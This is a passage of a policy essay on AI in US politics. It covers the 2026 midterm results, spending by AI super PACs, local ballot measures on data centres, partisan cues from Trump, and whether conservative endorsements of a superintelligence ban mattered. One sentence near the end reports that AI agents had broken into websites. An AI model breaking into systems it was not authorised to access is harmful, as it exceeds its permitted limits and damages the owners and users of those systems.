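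In Zaller's theory, partisan coding begins this way, when a trusted leader takes a side and lesser figures pass on the message. But Nicastro, writing in *The American Conservative*, called a political response to AI urgent and openly scorned the White House's version of events. A year earlier, the magazine had published an article mocking the right's fear of transhumanism. Trump's cue reached Republicans in office quickly, but it did not silence conservative writers.

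The cue may also be temporary. Trump signed the safety accord two weeks after the "hoax" posts, and Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that many Republicans would follow him if he also changed his mind about legislation.

### What the midterms decided

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, gave Democrats 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, and Republicans 169 and 44. WilmerHale called AI "a newly prominent issue" and noted that candidates of both parties campaigned on it. The campaign topics it listed were job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, but not superintelligence.

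Both parties raised AI in the 2026 midterms, but Democrats campaigned on it more. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott in Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and that Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers", in Ohio. Four days before the vote, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that the party was already turning anxiety about AI into a theme for the next presidential race.

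Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the victory. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gave AI part of the credit. In an article summarised by Newsroom America, the technology journalist Casey Newton put prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption first, and treated anger at the technology industry as another strong theme.

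Trahan went further than any of them, writing that candidates who promised rules on AI had obviously won. She cited exit polls, including NBC's, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can name several major factors, and a longtime Democratic voter may sincerely name data centres even if the issue didn't change their vote. Hashim's view is easier to defend. In a year when Democrats won seats in Kansas and South Carolina, almost anything they campaigned on would look popular.

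### How the rival AI groups fared

The election was also the first general election in which AI groups on both sides spent heavily, and the results offer a rough test of whether a candidate's position on AI mattered more than party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Much of the money for the groups that want more safeguards came from an AI company, Anthropic, which had given $40 million to Public First Action by the election.

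Leading the Future and the Public First network each have one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, and Public First thinks both parties must treat the issue as their own. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, draw on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Gage says they aim to make the industry's money a political liability and to make Democrats "the party that stands up to it".

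Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general-election races, all Republicans, and all three lost. Of these, it spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, whose opponent in South Carolina's Senate race called her "Data Center Darline". Its wins were mostly in safe seats. An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed three Republican candidates for the Senate, including Susan Collins of Maine, and they also lost. According to Stan, Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

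Public First did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans. The table counts the general-election candidates Gage names, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Candidates | Backed by industry groups | Backed by Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who won | 0 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Democrats who won | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |

The results in the table differ far more by party than by which side of the AI debate funded the candidate. Republicans with the safety movement's money lost almost as reliably as those with the industry's. The numbers are small, and a few of the seats were never in doubt, such as the one Scott Wiener won in San Francisco. But in one Florida district the two sides backed opposing candidates, and Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry's network, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. The table does not show that AI money is useless,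 since groups often choose close races, but it gives no support to the idea that voters were choosing between positions on AI regardless of party.

All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted for defeat lost, which gave the groups 11 wins between them because both targeted Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that nobody can easily separate the effect of the groups' spending from the Democratic wave. Donors may credit the spending anyway, since the groups that set out to make restraining AI a Democratic cause can point to 11 wins, while Public First, which tried to involve both parties, can point to only one Republican win.

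The biggest fight was among Democrats. In the June primary for New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's victory over Bores still left it with an opponent. That both leading candidates promised AI safety suggests that restraining AI is already close to orthodoxy among Democrats, at least in Manhattan.

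After that primary, Leicht wrote that the spending had frightened politicians and that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on AI. By November the Democrats' fear had faded, though most found it safer to attack data centres than to discuss the control of advanced models.

### Ballots on data centres

The strongest support for the populist reading comes from votes with no party labels on the ballot. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided with the industry on only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, which Trump had carried two years earlier. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to the city's charter.

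Gage calls this a horseshoe, in which left-wing populists and Trump's populists both oppose the tech right. The results fit the previous section's finding that Republican opposition to nearby data centres was rising quickly. Many Republicans must have voted against a data centre and for a Republican senator on the same day.

But these votes don't necessarily show support for restraining AI in general. People in Perry, Ohio, were voting on conditions for large data-centre operators that want tax breaks. Someone who would welcome superintelligence soon could have voted the same way to keep noise and electricity bills down.

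### Which reading fits best?

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Populist | Data-centre ballots, Sanders and Bannon, the Republican split in Florida | Party decided nearly every race with AI money in it |
| Democratic | Campaign advertisements, Trump's "hoax" posts, sponsors of the ban, laws in Democratic states | Republicans co-sponsor narrower safety bills, and voters of both parties are uneasy |
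| Conservative | Bannon, Beck and Moore's signatures, Hawley's speeches | No Republican in office backs a ban, and Public First's Republicans mostly lost |

The Democratic reading fits politicians best, and the populist one fits voters. This combination is unstable because, in Zaller's account, voters move towards their leaders. Republican voters should therefore gradually become less worried about AI if Trump and his successors keep calling the danger a hoax. But leaders influence voters most on subjects that people know only second-hand. Superintelligence is still one of those, whereas people who can hear a data centre from home have information that no leader controls. Republican voters could therefore stay worried about data centres while becoming less worried about superintelligence.

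The view that restraining AI is becoming a conservative cause has not held up so far. Gage found no political money behind Trump's populists, who appeared in the election only as voters and as candidates whom other factions courted. Adam Hamilton, who won in Kansas on a religious platform, was a moderate Democrat. Members of either party can evidently make a religious case for restraint, which may be better for campaigners than having only conservatives make it.

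It is also too simple to call restraining AI a Democratic cause, because Democrats agree on little about AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes several camps. Progressives around Sanders favour moratoriums, worker protections and new taxes. Business-friendly members prefer agreements that compensate communities near data centres, and would control the pace of advanced AI instead of banning it. Others want to start with rules that most people already accept, such as disclosure, or follow the safety groups on auditing and chip exports. One Democratic insider described the party's position as "various tribes warring in the dark". Irwin and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence could now get serious consideration, unlike in 2025, but it remains the position of one Democratic faction.

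### Why a law still needs Republicans

Whatever happens to opinion, Democrats will need some Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. With 55 seats, Democrats need five Republicans if they all vote together. (Hashim, writing the morning after the election, thought they might have 56 seats and need only four.) Trump could then veto the bill. To override him, Democrats would need two thirds of each chamber, which WilmerHale calculates would take about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators.

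Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the defeat will embolden Republicans to defy Trump, and that Trump, who hates losing, may blame the advisers who tied him to the industry. Hawley's call for a data-centre moratorium after the election suggests that at least one Republican has been emboldened.

The opposite is also plausible, because waves mostly remove a party's members in competitive seats. The Republicans who survived are more likely to represent places where Trump is popular and the primary is a greater threat than the general election, so they have more to fear from him than from a Democratic wave. Public First's experience also points this way, since four of the five Republicans who accepted its support will not be in office to vote.

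The investigations that both WilmerHale and Irwin and colleagues expect could widen the gap. Democrats plan to examine the White House's dealings with AI companies, and WilmerHale expects questions about donations to Trump's White House ballroom. Even if these questions are proper, a Republican watching on television will see Democrats attacking Trump, and may reasonably conclude that restraining AI is part of the same effort.

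The 2028 campaign could harden the parties' positions further. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Where the candidates stand on AI* that the front-runners in both parties had already taken clear positions by December 2026. Transformer published Trahan's essay beside a Republican one, *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, apparently by Nathaniel Moran. Judging by their titles, Democrats offer to write rules and Republicans offer to win a race, though Moran has a kill-switch bill to his name. JD Vance's allies have ties to the pro-industry side. Irwin and colleagues reported that the directors of Innovation Council Action, which favours faster development, include executives at Sacks's venture capital firm and someone who apparently oversees Vance's relationships with donors.

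### What conservative endorsements can and cannot do

The most obvious benefit of the 2025 endorsements was that they made it hard for critics to describe the text as a left-wing project, because Bannon, Beck and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals had signed it. Sanders drew on this advantage when he told the Pro-Human Assembly that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. He then weakened it by calling Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", as Curi reported. Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that Republicans who heard only the remark about Trump would remember that it came from Sanders.

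The protection was also incomplete because opponents changed the accusation. Once they could no longer say that only the left was worried, they blamed effective altruists, which let them treat conservative critics as dupes of someone else's donors. The safety movement's dependence on Anthropic made this easier. Transformer reported that the Department of Defense designated the company a supply chain risk early in 2026, so a Republican who took Public First's help was taking it from a network that relied on a company in open dispute with the administration. Leicht had warned that a movement concentrated in a few organisations is easy for opponents to describe and attack.

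Endorsements from divisive people can also alienate the other side. A Democrat who thinks Bannon is a threat to democracy has some reason to distrust whatever he promotes, and the vaccine experiment suggests that an endorser from the other party helps little. So far the damage looks small. Progressive politicians shared a stage with him, and Democratic voters did not turn against regulation. This may be because he asked for something they already wanted, or because most Democrats never heard about it.

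A broad alliance may have its largest effect on its own agenda. Its groups agree most easily about harms their members can already see, so electricity bills, jobs and children come first. In November candidates campaigned on those subjects and voters decided on data centres, while the prohibition that Bannon and Beck had signed on to hardly came up. Campaigners can call this progress, since a politician who has attacked an AI company once will find it easier to do so again. Moratoriums on data centres could also slow the companies more than any statement has. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity.

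The narrower agenda would not necessarily stop the laboratories. Newton pointed out that they can move data centres to other states, other countries or even space. A company short of computing power might also put research ahead of customers and keep training its most advanced models. The narrower agenda could even leave the public less angry. If Congress passes a popular law on chatbots and electricity prices, many legislators will feel they have dealt with AI.

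### The case that the endorsements mattered little

A sceptic can make a strong case that the signatures of October 2025 changed almost nothing. The largest Republican revolt over AI, against the moratorium on state AI laws, had succeeded nearly four months earlier. Pew's polls did not show that Bannon and Beck had made Republican voters more worried. No Republican in office followed them in endorsing a prohibition, and Bannon himself mostly asked for other things.

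When the politics did shift, in the autumn of 2026, there were more immediate causes than conservative support for a ban. AI agents had broken into websites, and people inside the leading companies were calling for a slowdown. Trump still dismissed the danger. A former White House strategist, a famous broadcaster and evangelical leaders with access to the president could not prevent that, so their influence over the most important Republican was plainly limited.

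The best reply is that conservative signatories may have kept Republicans from treating fear of superintelligence as a left-wing eccentricity from the start, as many came to treat fear of climate change. Without those signatories, Moran or Hawley might have found it harder to write safety bills. This is plausible but very difficult to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if FLI had recruited only scientists and Democrats. Hawley, at least, did not need the statement in order to act, since he had made his speech and introduced his bill before FLI released it.

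The sceptic is probably right about votes and laws. The endorsements were more likely to affect what conservatives felt free to say, and Nicastro's article is the sort we would expect if they did. But *The American Conservative* was criticising Republican presidents long before the debate over superintelligence, so he might have written it without the endorsements.
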